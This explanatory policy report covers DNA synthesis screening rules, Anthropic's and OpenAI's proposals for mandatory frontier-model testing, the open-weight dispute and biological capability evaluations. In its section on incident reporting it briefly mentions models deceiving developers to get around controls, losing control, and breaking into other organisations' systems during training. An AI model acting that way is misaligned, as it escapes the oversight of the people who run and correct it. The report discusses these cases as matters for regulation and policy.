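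| Measure | What it covers | Whether it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, founded in 2009 | Sequence and customer checks by member companies | No. Members promise one another to comply. |
| ISO 20688-2 (2024) | Production of synthetic genes, including screening | Only where a law or contract refers to it. |
| US health department guidance (2010, revised 2023) | Suppliers, and since 2023 customers and machine makers too | No. |
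| US framework (2024) | DNA and machines that federally funded life scientists buy | It was a condition of funding until its replacement in November 2026. |
| US national policy (November 2026) | The same buyers, with certified suppliers and tested software | Yes, in phases, with full force from October 2027. |
| UK screening guidance (2024) | Suppliers and users of synthetic DNA in the UK | No. |
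| EU biotechnology proposal (December 2025) | Sellers of synthetic DNA and synthesis machines in the EU | Not unless the European Parliament and member governments adopt it. |

Gammack, whose company belongs to the consortium, calls the group's protocol useful but "largely an honor system". He writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that responsible suppliers accept the cost and delay of screening, while a supplier that skips it may win the order. This incentive is real, though Gammack also has a commercial reason to complain about such rivals.

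*Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010), from the health department (HHS), recommended checks without requiring them, so it did not change that incentive. It followed a 60-day consultation that drew only 22 responses. The current version also advises everyone who passes on a sequence of concern to keep a record of the transfer, according to *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from the department's preparedness office (ASPR).

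In April 2024 the White House added money to the advice. Researchers with federal life-science grants would have to buy from suppliers that screened, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* records. A year later President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework. The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

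The new policy is much stricter than the old one. Federally funded researchers may buy synthetic DNA, RNA and synthesis machines only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, has verified. It must also check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and will test suppliers by posing as an attacker instead of relying on their assurances.

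Researchers who violate these duties can immediately lose their funding and be barred from federal money for up to five years. One researcher's violation can also count against a whole university.

But a laboratory, company or individual without federal money may still buy from any supplier. The policy was written in the hope that suppliers will screen all orders, NTI notes, but it includes no mechanism to make that happen. A later administration could also withdraw the policy without asking Congress.

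The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, gives away open-source screening software called the Common Mechanism and works on technical standards. It cannot require anyone to use either, but the software matters because a small supplier that can screen for free has less excuse not to. Tessa Alexanian, who spent several years building the tool and promoting it around the world, moved in November to Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds biosecurity work. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) announced her appointment and welcomed the new American policy as a big step.

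### The Cotton–Klobuchar bill

Congress already had a bill when the letter appeared. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act on 29 January 2026, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota, joined him. It would extend screening to buyers without federal funding. The National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) lists its main provisions:

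- The Secretary of Commerce would require DNA suppliers to screen orders and customers.
- NIST would run a "sandbox", a controlled setting for trying out biosecurity tools.
- The government would review all its existing powers over biosecurity, plan how to fill the gaps, and start carrying out the plan within current law.

AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* says the duty would apply to every supplier selling to American customers, wherever the supplier is based, and that auditors would test whether the screening works. Fines could reach $500,000 for a person and $750,000 for an organisation, according to the bill's text as quoted by Fleetwood in *Congress Introduces Bill to Federally Control DNA Used to Create Pandemic Pathogens*, a newsletter article hostile to the bill.

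Fleetwood complains that the government would control the genetic material that scientists need for vaccines as well as the material for pathogens. The bill would let officials decide which sequences need checking, and they could make the list too broad. But a vaccine maker could still order a listed sequence after showing who it is and what the work is for, as it already must with any supplier that follows the consortium's protocol.

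The Senate's commerce committee received the bill in January. By 12 November, neither that bill nor a House bill, H.R. 10197, had become law. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two and aims for enactment early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. That would miss the letter's deadline, and the sponsors would have to reintroduce their bills, because bills lapse if they haven't passed by the end of a Congress.

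California may act sooner. Assembly Bill 1864 would impose similar duties within the state, and the June signatories asked states to consider such laws. Gammack, one of those signatories, gives California credit for acting but would prefer a federal law, because he thinks differing state rules would be hard to administer and easy to avoid.

### Foreign suppliers and desktop machines

A federal law would also have limited force abroad. American authorities could enforce it against a foreign supplier that ships to the United States, by fining the company's local business or stopping its parcels, but not against one that sells to a customer in a third country. A pathogen made there could still spread to the United States.

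By 2030, Sentinel wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screened and 90% of those caught a dangerous order, an order sent to a random supplier would be caught 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72). A determined buyer wouldn't choose at random, so Sentinel also wants policies to leave outsiders unsure which suppliers are lax. The American policy makes that harder because researchers have to know which suppliers are certified, and anyone who knows that can guess which ones are lax.

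Desktop synthesisers make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, so no supplier sees the order. The November policy requires new machines to refuse any job that verified software has not approved, with limited exceptions for offline use. Speaking to *Science*, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University criticised the policy for doing little about the many machines already in laboratories. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of the *Science* article, reports that manufacturers may offer to exchange or buy back old machines but don't have to. Monrad and colleagues write that, as far as they can tell, nobody anywhere works full-time on securing desktop synthesisers.

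An international mandate would need provisions that the June letter leaves out. Each government would have to apply the mandate to suppliers on its territory, wherever their customers are, and to makers of DNA synthesis machines. Resolution 1540 already gives governments a general duty to control materials related to biological weapons, and a screening law could be one way to meet it.

Governments would then need to agree on what to look for. The 2024 American framework relied on American lists, including an export-control list for orders from abroad, and other countries are not obliged to adopt them. A shared list would be simple to check but would miss new designs. A shared test of screening software would adapt better, but the testers would have to keep its contents secret because publishing them would show which sequences the software catches. ISO's standard is the obvious starting point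 because suppliers in many countries can already use it.

Customer checks are also harder across borders. A British supplier can easily confirm that a scientist works at a British university, but it may know nothing about a two-year-old company on another continent and would need to ask someone in that country. Suppliers would also need a lawful way to warn one another about a refused customer, who might otherwise try another supplier. Trade secrets and privacy law would make this hard to agree on, and no government has an obvious reason to trust every other government with a list of its scientists' orders.

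The cost of screening could be an obstacle for poorer countries. The Hindustan Times suggests that India, with its large drug industry, could maintain screening software cheaply for laboratories at home and across the Global South. Governments may be more likely to take up this proposal because it offers business as well as security.

American law could extend screening to other countries without a treaty. If it required screening from everyone who sells to American customers, many foreign suppliers would probably screen all their orders instead of running two systems. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that access to the American market could therefore spread screening further than diplomacy would. She recommends aligning American rules with ISO standards, and notes parallel efforts in the UK, the EU and New Zealand. Her argument is persuasive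 for large exporters, but less so for suppliers that sell only at home or to neighbouring countries, because they have no American sales to lose. The EU proposal would help, since a second large market with similar rules would leave fewer suppliers outside both.

### Cost, delay and other objections

As DNA gets cheaper, screening makes up a larger share of its price. Gronvall said that software handles most orders, but a near-match takes up the time of "a highly-paid employee", and that cost doesn't fall with the price of DNA (KPBS (2019)).

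A hypothetical supplier with 100,000 orders a year, whose software flags 1% of them, would have 1,000 to review. At an hour each, the reviews would take one employee a little over half a working year. If the supplier widened the search to catch redesigned proteins, and the software then flagged 5%, the reviews would take nearly three employees. Reviewing false alarms costs far more than the software. A large company can afford the extra staff, but a small one may not be able to.

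Gronvall wanted to require all federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen, so that screening would become an advantage rather than a burden. The November policy does almost exactly that. But suppliers with only private customers still have an incentive not to screen, which is the strongest argument for a law that covers the whole market. Such a law could also favour the large companies that helped to shape it, and Hopkins lists regulatory capture among the risks.

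Delay worries researchers more than price. Gammack admits that screening holds up some orders. Most customers should wait only briefly, because only flagged orders need human review and a known laboratory can quickly explain its order. The burden falls mainly on scientists who study dangerous pathogens, including vaccine developers, and on newcomers without a well-known institution behind them. Sentinel's four targets include cheap and easy access for legitimate customers, so even strong supporters of screening accept that a system that slowed ordinary science would have failed.

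The American penalties may add to the delay. A university that could lose federal money over one careless purchase has good reason to check its scientists' orders itself before the supplier does. 王 reports that Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who signed the June letter, expects the policy to create a lot of extra work for universities' biosafety officers. NIST also has much to do in a short time, and its duties under the policy depend on money that Congress may not provide.

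An older objection is that law moves too slowly for biotechnology. An essay in Issues in Science and Technology's *Double-Edged DNA* argued that regulations are slow to write and hard to change, and preferred voluntary guidelines with government encouragement. The government has since taken 15 months longer than planned to replace one framework, which supports the concern about speed, but some suppliers still skip screening under voluntary guidelines. A law can also require screening and leave the technical details to an agency. NTI proposes that the Department of Commerce issue rules within a year of a law's enactment and review them every two years.

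Screening also covers only one way of obtaining a pathogen. Gronvall told *Science* that scientists have many ways to modify DNA without ordering it, and that she wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which also help against natural outbreaks. She still considers screening necessary.

Monrad and colleagues at Sentinel write that AI agents and new laboratory techniques have already made many current screening methods inadequate unless they are updated. They are optimistic about the updates, but say they would give screening a lower priority if it became much less reliable than they hoped. They have started a second programme on contract research companies, automated laboratories and suppliers of live pathogens.

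## Anthropic's proposal for mandatory testing of frontier models

A week after the heads of four AI companies asked Congress to regulate DNA suppliers, Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, which would put duties on AI developers, including Anthropic itself. It is the most detailed proposal for testing that any AI developer has made. Anthropic wrote the framework mainly for the US federal government and encouraged other countries and US states to adapt it.

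One part of the framework covers society's defences, such as DNA screening, outbreak detection and stocks of protective equipment, and the other sets out what developers would have to do.

### Who would have to comply

The rules would apply to developers of models that take more than 10^25 operations to train, if the developer either earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

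The spending condition does most to keep small companies out, because few start-ups spend $1 billion a year. A well-funded start-up can afford the computing needed to reach 10^25 operations, which takes a month on 10,000 H100 chips. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, that comes to about $14 million.

The duties concern four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. Anthropic chose them because the harm would be severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term. Chemical weapons aren't on the list, although OpenAI includes them in its proposal. At least once a year, a government agency would review the criteria that determine which developers are covered.

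### What developers would publish and report

Each developer would publish a safety framework that explains how it evaluates the four risks and decides on releases, and names the executive responsible. Every year it would certify that it had followed the framework, and face civil penalties for a material misstatement. Two other documents would describe the models.

A **system card** covers one model. A developer would have to publish one when it releases a model to the general public that is materially more capable in one of the four areas than the developer's earlier models, or that has materially weaker safeguards than a comparable model. The card would summarise the tests, the results and any change in the overall risk. A release to selected customers wouldn't trigger this duty. The Miami Herald reports that Anthropic at first released Claude Mythos, a model that is very good at finding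 software flaws, only to selected partners.

A **risk report** assesses the danger that remains after safeguards. It covers all the models a developer offers to outsiders, plus any substantially riskier ones it uses internally, and is due at least every six months. A reader of the public version should be able to reach much the same conclusion as someone with full access. This will be difficult for biology, where the most convincing evidence may be too dangerous to publish.

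Developers would also have 15 days to tell the agency about a "critical safety incident", counted from its discovery. The term covers four things:

- theft of a model's weights, or malicious tampering with them
- harm resulting from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

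Under this narrow definition, a developer that caught a customer using its model to plan a biological attack would have no duty to report the attempt, because no harm had yet occurred. Anthropic suggests separate channels for sharing intelligence about such threats but does not make their use compulsory. The definition also predates the attack on Hugging Face, which injured nobody and might not have qualified. In September, Lehane proposed a duty that would fit that case better. A developer whose model broke into another organisation's protected systems during training or testing would have to notify the victim promptly in writing.

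### The outside evaluator

Within six months of the law's enactment, every covered developer would have to "regularly" engage at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would get the unredacted risk report and system cards, access to the developer's most capable models, and reasonable answers to relevant questions. It would publish a review in which it stated whether the report was adequate, whether the redactions were justified and whether it disagreed about the level of risk. The evaluator would have to protect confidential information, but the developer generally couldn't restrict what it published in any other way.

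A developer that picks its own evaluator can pick a lenient one, which Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping". Anthropic suggests that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their reasoning, and that developers be randomly assigned highly rated ones, particularly when the stakes are high. Evaluators might also be paid from a shared industry fund and have to wait before taking a job with a developer. Random assignment would be the strongest of these measures because developers could no longer choose their evaluators, but Anthropic offers it only as a possibility.

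Anthropic's current practice partly matches its proposal. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, but SecureBio, the company's reviewer for biology, can't. A law requiring only one evaluator that can publish freely might leave that arrangement in place. To prevent this, legislators would have to require unrestricted publication for each of the four risks.

### Blocking a model

Anthropic is firm about penalties for lying, for skipping required evaluations and for failing to report incidents. On blocking a model it is much more tentative, and presents "possible approaches". In the main one, an agency could act in four situations:

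1. The developer hasn't completed and published the required documents, or no independent evaluation has taken place.
2. The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access.
4. The developer's assessment or the independent evaluation found that a model in use poses a significant risk of catastrophe, even with its safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, or a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the problem. In extreme cases it could restrict access to a model already in use.

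Anthropic also lists ways to limit this power. The agency might have to go to court for every remedy, with a fast track or temporary orders for imminent dangers. It would have to treat equally capable models alike, and developers could appeal quickly. The concern about arbitrary power had a real example that same month, when the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model.

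Another suggested limit could cause trouble in biology. The agency could act only in the four listed situations, not on its own assessment of risk. Intelligence services might learn that a terrorist group was getting real help from a model that both the developer and its evaluator had judged safe. If the paperwork and the evaluation were in order, the agency would have no ground to act. Anthropic hopes that a government body will eventually be able to do the evaluator's job. That would largely solve the problem, because the government's own finding would then count.

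### Aircraft certification and the framework's outside review

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, his essay of 10 June, Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft. He wants regulation modelled on agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify an airliner's design before the aircraft can carry passengers. He writes that models should undergo technical testing and auditing, and that the government should block or reverse the release of any that don't meet high safety standards. Either a government agency or private organisations authorised and inspected by the government could do the testing.

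The framework doesn't require a model to pass an outside test before each release. The developer must publish its own results when it releases a model, but the outside evaluator reviews the latest risk report on a recurring schedule. The fourth ground for action concerns models "as deployed", so it applies only once a model is in use. This is more like auditing a listed company's published accounts than certifying an aircraft.

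A dangerous model could therefore reach the public before it reaches an outside reviewer. The agency could then stop the developer's next model and perhaps limit the one already released. The essay's language about blocking releases suggests stronger control than this. The framework would allow Congress to close the gap by defining "regularly" to mean before every major release.

For example, an imagined developer called Alder trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, earns $200 million a year from AI and spends $1.4 billion on research. Its revenue is too low to bring it under the rules, but its spending is high enough. It publishes risk reports in January and July, and its evaluator publishes a review of each one two months later.

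- **1 April:** Alder releases the model to the public with a system card. It found a large improvement in biology but considers its safeguards sufficient. No outsider has to agree.
- **10 May:** Staff discover that someone has stolen the weights. Alder has until 25 May to report it.
- **July:** Alder's new risk report includes the model, and the evaluator starts work.
- **September:** The evaluator concludes that the model poses a significant risk of helping someone make a biological weapon, despite the safeguards. Alder disagrees, but the evaluator's finding is enough for the agency to act.

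By then the model has been available for five months. Under the version with court enforcement, the agency still has to sue. It can ask for a fine and a ban on new releases, and in extreme cases for limits on the existing model, but none of these would retrieve the stolen copy.

Birch trains a larger model than Alder's, using 4 × 10^25 operations. The company earns $450 million and spends $900 million on research, just below both financial thresholds. Under the framework it would have no duties, not even to report a theft, though other laws might still apply. Anthropic proposes no lighter set of duties for companies in Birch's position.

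### From voluntary tests to a power to block

Amodei has supported mandatory tests since at least November 2024. American and British government institutes had just published their tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had submitted voluntarily. "I think we absolutely have to make the testing mandatory," he said at a government summit in San Francisco, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Mandatory Safety Tests Needed for AI Models* (2024). He said that companies had published safety plans but nobody could verify that they were following them. He also wanted the testing requirements to stay flexible.

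In 2025 Anthropic campaigned for milder rules, supporting laws in California and New York that require developers to disclose their safety practices. It supported a similar law in Illinois in early 2026. Anthropic also wanted the law to forbid companies from lying about whether they follow their own safety plans and from punishing employees who report violations.

Amodei writes in the essay that the risks were not yet clear enough to write good tests into law. His experience with Anthropic's own voluntary policy had made him cautious. When safety requirements are a fixed list, he says, items that matter very little can easily take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. He hoped that disclosure would produce the evidence for better-targeted rules. He also admits that milder measures "felt like all that was possible" politically.

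Claude Mythos Preview changed Amodei's view of what the evidence could support. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the company's proposals that shares the essay's title, credits the model with finding thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. This is strong evidence of danger in computer security. Amodei's claim that biological risks "may soon follow" is an extrapolation, but it is also a reason to test for them. Between 2024 and 2026, his views changed more on what a government should be able to do with a bad result than on whether tests should be compulsory.

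### OpenAI's call for mandatory rules

OpenAI also asked for binding rules. The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reports that Lehane called for mandatory national regulation on 9 September, when several states had passed AI laws but Congress had not yet enacted a federal framework. He wanted the rules to be "capability-based" and referred readers to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a plan OpenAI had published on 2 June.

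Anthropic's proposal would require developers of the most capable models to submit them for evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI safety institute, before public release. CAISI would test both the model and its safeguards and could recommend changes, but it could not approve or block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

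| | Anthropic's framework | Amodei's essay | OpenAI's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers above 10^25 operations and a revenue or spending threshold | Developers of models above a compute threshold | Developers of "the most capable frontier models", with no figure given |
| Outside test before release | Not required; outsiders review regularly | Implied by the comparison with aircraft | Required once CAISI has the staff and skills |
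| Power to stop a release | An agency or court, on listed grounds | The government, in light of an outside assessment | None; the developer decides |

Anthropic's framework would give an agency some power to block a model's release but doesn't require anyone outside the company to examine the model first. OpenAI proposes that a government body examine models before release, without the power to block them. A rule would need both outside examination and the power to block a release to keep a dangerous model from reaching the public, and only Amodei's essay comes close to asking for both. Even Lehane's September call for standards on slowing or stopping development didn't include a public body with the power to order a slowdown or halt.

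OpenAI's test has other weaknesses. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a line-by-line commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) points out that the deadline makes the requirement dependent on CAISI's capacity. If the agency were understaffed, it would miss deadlines and models would be released untested. She also notes that OpenAI never defines "severe risk", although several of its provisions depend on the term. The plan does include one indirect sanction, which would bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that had skipped a recognised evaluation.

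The companies also disagree about state laws. OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws that cover the same risks once a full federal system exists. Khan warns that overriding them too early would remove working laws years before the federal tests are ready. Anthropic opposes any override unless the federal law is at least as strong as its own framework, and even then wants it to be narrow. In the meantime, Lehane supports stronger state laws, including a California bill on designating independent organisations to assess AI risks and another on standards for AI auditors.

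### Cost, incumbents and an ageing threshold

The best-known critic of Anthropic's proposals is David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, Kahn (2026) reports that Sacks accuses Anthropic of using fear to obtain rules that only Anthropic can easily comply with. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Get the White House Off Its Back* describes an earlier dispute in which a White House official similarly accused the company of seeking "regulatory capture". Sacks also said that an AI agency would resemble the Department of Motor Vehicles, the state offices where Americans get driving licences, with models waiting in long queues for approval, and that China would not accept the same constraints.

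Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to write rules that slow the largest companies and favour smaller ones, usually by exempting developers below a certain revenue or training cost. The framework includes such an exemption, which would cover most start-ups.

The problem arises when a company grows enough to reach the thresholds. Khan calls the audits and tests in OpenAI's plan a "tollbooth" at the entrance to the frontier, and the same concern applies to Anthropic's. If compliance cost $10 million a year, it would take 2% of revenue at a company with AI revenue of $500 million, but about 0.015% at Anthropic, whose annual revenue was running at about $65 billion in August. The rules would therefore give incumbents an advantage, but a modest one, because compliance would cost little compared with the chips, data and researchers that a frontier developer needs anyway. Public or pooled funding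 for evaluators, which Anthropic suggests, could reduce the advantage further.

Kahn answers Sacks by pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but restaurants are cheap to open, while Khan counts roughly five frontier laboratories. Kahn is more persuasive on China, which already has stricter laws than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. But those laws don't require tests for biological weapons, so his point only partly answers the complaint that American developers would carry a burden their Chinese rivals escape. The complaint about queues applies more to the essay than to the framework, which doesn't require developers to get anyone's approval before release. OpenAI's deadline would prevent long queues, but it would let some models be released untested.

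The compute threshold will also become outdated as training becomes more efficient. If Epoch AI's estimated trend continues and the price of renting compute stays the same, matching a model that now costs $14 million to train will cost less than $2 million in two years. Anthropic expects this, and proposes the annual review and perhaps a later switch to a threshold based on capability.

Lowering the compute figure or replacing it with a capability test would still leave some dangerous models untested, because a developer also has to meet the revenue or spending condition. A company of 50 people could train a model that gives real help with biological weapons and still be exempt. Specialised biological models such as Evo 2 would also be exempt. Protecting small developers therefore conflicts with testing every dangerous model, and the conflict will grow as training gets cheaper. A reasonable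 compromise would be to require a cheap initial test of any model with signs of dangerous biological ability, whoever made it, and to require the reports and audits only from large companies.

Alex Amadori of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, says the proposal is far too weak. He argues that governments must restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide, because a rule about deployment would still let companies race to build it. The framework partly addresses models that a company uses only internally, since risk reports must cover the riskiest of them, but it wouldn't limit how fast a company trains new ones. Amodei has since moved closer to Amadori's position by calling for limits on the pace of development.

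### The dispute over open-weight models

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) that the Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese developers accused of copying American ones. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published a letter urging Washington not to restrict open models. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, according to Quartz. The letter had 235 signatories by 2 August, by the count in Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

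Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argued that open models make AI cheaper, strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. Its signatories admitted that developers lose control of the weights on release and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they thought openness would let more people find and fix weaknesses, and that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. They warned against "premature restrictions" and preferred protections against "real and demonstrated harms".

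Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it had a commercial reason not to sign the letter. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had pointed out that closed-model companies benefit when governments scrutinize open models more closely. In a post on Anthropic's website on 27 July, Amodei denied wanting a ban. He conceded that banning American businesses from using Chinese open models would shield American AI companies from competition, and argued that it would do nothing about terrorists, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

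He asked instead for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. He agreed with much of the letter, but not with its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology he expected attackers to have the advantage, because a defence against a new virus takes years to build and distribute "in the best case". He wrote that testing should settle such questions.

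Amodei has the better argument on biological weapons. Waiting for demonstrated harm is tolerable when people can repair the damage, but the first demonstrated biological harm could be an epidemic. The letter's argument is stronger when applied to the many open models that are nowhere near dangerous, and Amodei would exempt those.

Amodei's test would still be harder for open models to pass, even with identical rules, because testers would have to assume that some users will remove the safeguards. He mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training methods that might make open models safer. If those methods fail, a capable open model could fail a test that an equally capable closed model passes. The different results would reflect a real difference in risk, but they would also benefit Anthropic, which is a good reason to have someone with no stake in either business model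 run the test.

The dispute shows the main weakness of the framework's timing. An agency can restrict a hosted model five months after release, as in Alder's case, but it can't recall a model whose weights are public. Testing such a model is of much use only before release. Amodei asked for tests before release in July, but the June framework doesn't require them.

An American law would also have little power over a company like Moonshot. Amodei wrote that testing "would need to be global" to be effective, so the Chinese Communist Party would have to agree. He thought it might, at least on biological weapons, because preventing them is in China's interest too. Two months later he asked the Security Council for common testing standards, but Chinese developers would have to meet them only if the Chinese government chose to enforce them.

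## What a common biological test would have to measure

Anthropic and OpenAI both want the law to require biological tests of frontier models, and Amodei wants a common global standard. Nobody has settled what such a test should measure. Evaluators ask models expert questions, give them longer computer tasks, and run controlled trials in which people do biology with and without AI. Developers usually combine these methods. Anthropic listed ten biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4.5, which it released in November 2025.

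The methods can give very different impressions of models from the same period. In 2025 the leading model scored higher than almost every virologist on a written test, but access to such models made little measurable difference to novices in a laboratory.

### Expert question sets

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) of 2025 is the best-known evidence for the AI executives' claim that models outperform virologists. SecureBio, the non-profit that reviews Anthropic's biological risk assessments, made the test.

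SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how 68 virologists wrote more than 500 questions for the test from their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. Each describes a practical laboratory problem and asks what went wrong or what to do next.

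Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on their matched questions. Scores have risen since then:

| Model | Date | VCT score |
|---|---|---|
| Human virologists | 2025 | 22.1% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48% |
| GPT-5.5, before release | April 2026 | 52.0% |
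| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | about 54% |

The score for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 and found that it beat every expert who had taken the test. The newest score is from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

A specialist can score 22% and still judge most individual statements correctly, because the marking is harsh. Each question offers between four and ten statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out all the correct ones (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). Suppose a question has six statements and a virologist judges each one correctly 78% of the time. The chance of getting all six right is 0.78^6, or about 22%. Someone who is right 90% of the time would score 53%, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's 54%. On these rough assumptions, the models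 still lead, but by 90% to 78% on individual statements, a smaller gap than 54% to 22% on whole questions.

The answer key is the consensus of a few virologists, so the test measures how often a test-taker agrees with them. SecureBio thinks models do well because they have learned from the written experience of the whole field, while each virologist knows only part of it. It also found a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the key. Such disagreements matter more as scores rise, because the test's makers have to work out whether the model or the key is wrong.

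A high score on the Virology Capabilities Test is good evidence that a model can advise someone who describes a technical problem clearly. It doesn't show that a novice would ask the right question, notice a bad answer or have the manual skill to follow a good one. The test also doesn't measure danger directly, because it covers methods that scientists routinely use for beneficial research and leaves out material that SecureBio considered too hazardous.

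Question sets are still likely to form part of any common standard because they are cheap and easy to repeat. SecureBio runs each model through the VCT at least ten times, and the margin of error for GPT-5.5 was only 0.3 percentage points. But once models beat every available expert, a further rise in the score gives little information about what has changed in the world.

### Longer tasks done by the model

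In an agentic test, the model gets software tools and a goal, and must plan and carry out many steps. SecureBio asks models to write code for a laboratory robot, run a protein-design project with specialist software, and rebuild a published biological AI tool from the scientific paper describing it. In the rebuilding task, GPT-5.6 Sol recovered an average of 82% of the original tools' performance. Question sets can't measure whether a model can operate such tools for a user who couldn't operate them alone.

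Failures are harder to interpret than successes. SecureBio saw GPT-5.5 reason well about biology and then lose marks for simple mistakes, such as badly indented code, that a user with a little programming experience could fix. The model also refused many of the protein-design tasks, but sometimes suggested a supposedly safer alternative that met many of the original task's criteria. Evaluators who count every refusal as a failure would understate what a user could learn from these answers.

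Passing a test also doesn't prove that a model's output would work in a laboratory. A protein that looks right on a computer may not work in a cell, and an experiment may fail even if the model writes good instructions for the robot.

### Trials with people

The most direct way to measure uplift is a controlled trial. Early trials were very small. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one by Anthropic, in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan. It lists none by six other developers.

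Zhang and colleagues ran a larger trial on computer tasks. Some novices had only the internet, while others also had several leading models from 2025. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. On the VCT, novices with AI scored 27.7% and those without it scored 5.1%, compared with 22.2% for experts without AI.

Across all the tasks, the paper describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself rose by a factor of roughly three and a half, from about 5% to just over 17%, which is still a large effect. The sample was small, with ten people doing the written and multiple-choice tasks and 47 others doing the programming tasks.

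The models often did better alone than with a novice's help. This suggests that novices weren't using the models' full capabilities, and that the same models could become more useful as people learn to work with them.

The largest laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), gave a less alarming result. Its 153 participants were people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their safety classifiers.

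For eight weeks the participants worked alone on five tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless and carried a fluorescent protein. Nobody told them which methods or materials to use. The researchers who judged the results didn't know which participants had used AI.

The main outcome was whether participants completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference far too small to be meaningful.

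Other results favoured AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with AI was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks, they estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from a modest hindrance to a large benefit. The researchers did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than a planned one.

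Experts can reasonably disagree about how reassuring the trial is. A sceptic of AI risk would stress that it tested people in a real laboratory, where written tests are poor predictors of performance. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model or other resource. In the DNA task, models often gave wrong sequences and reagents, which a novice could not easily spot. The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks.

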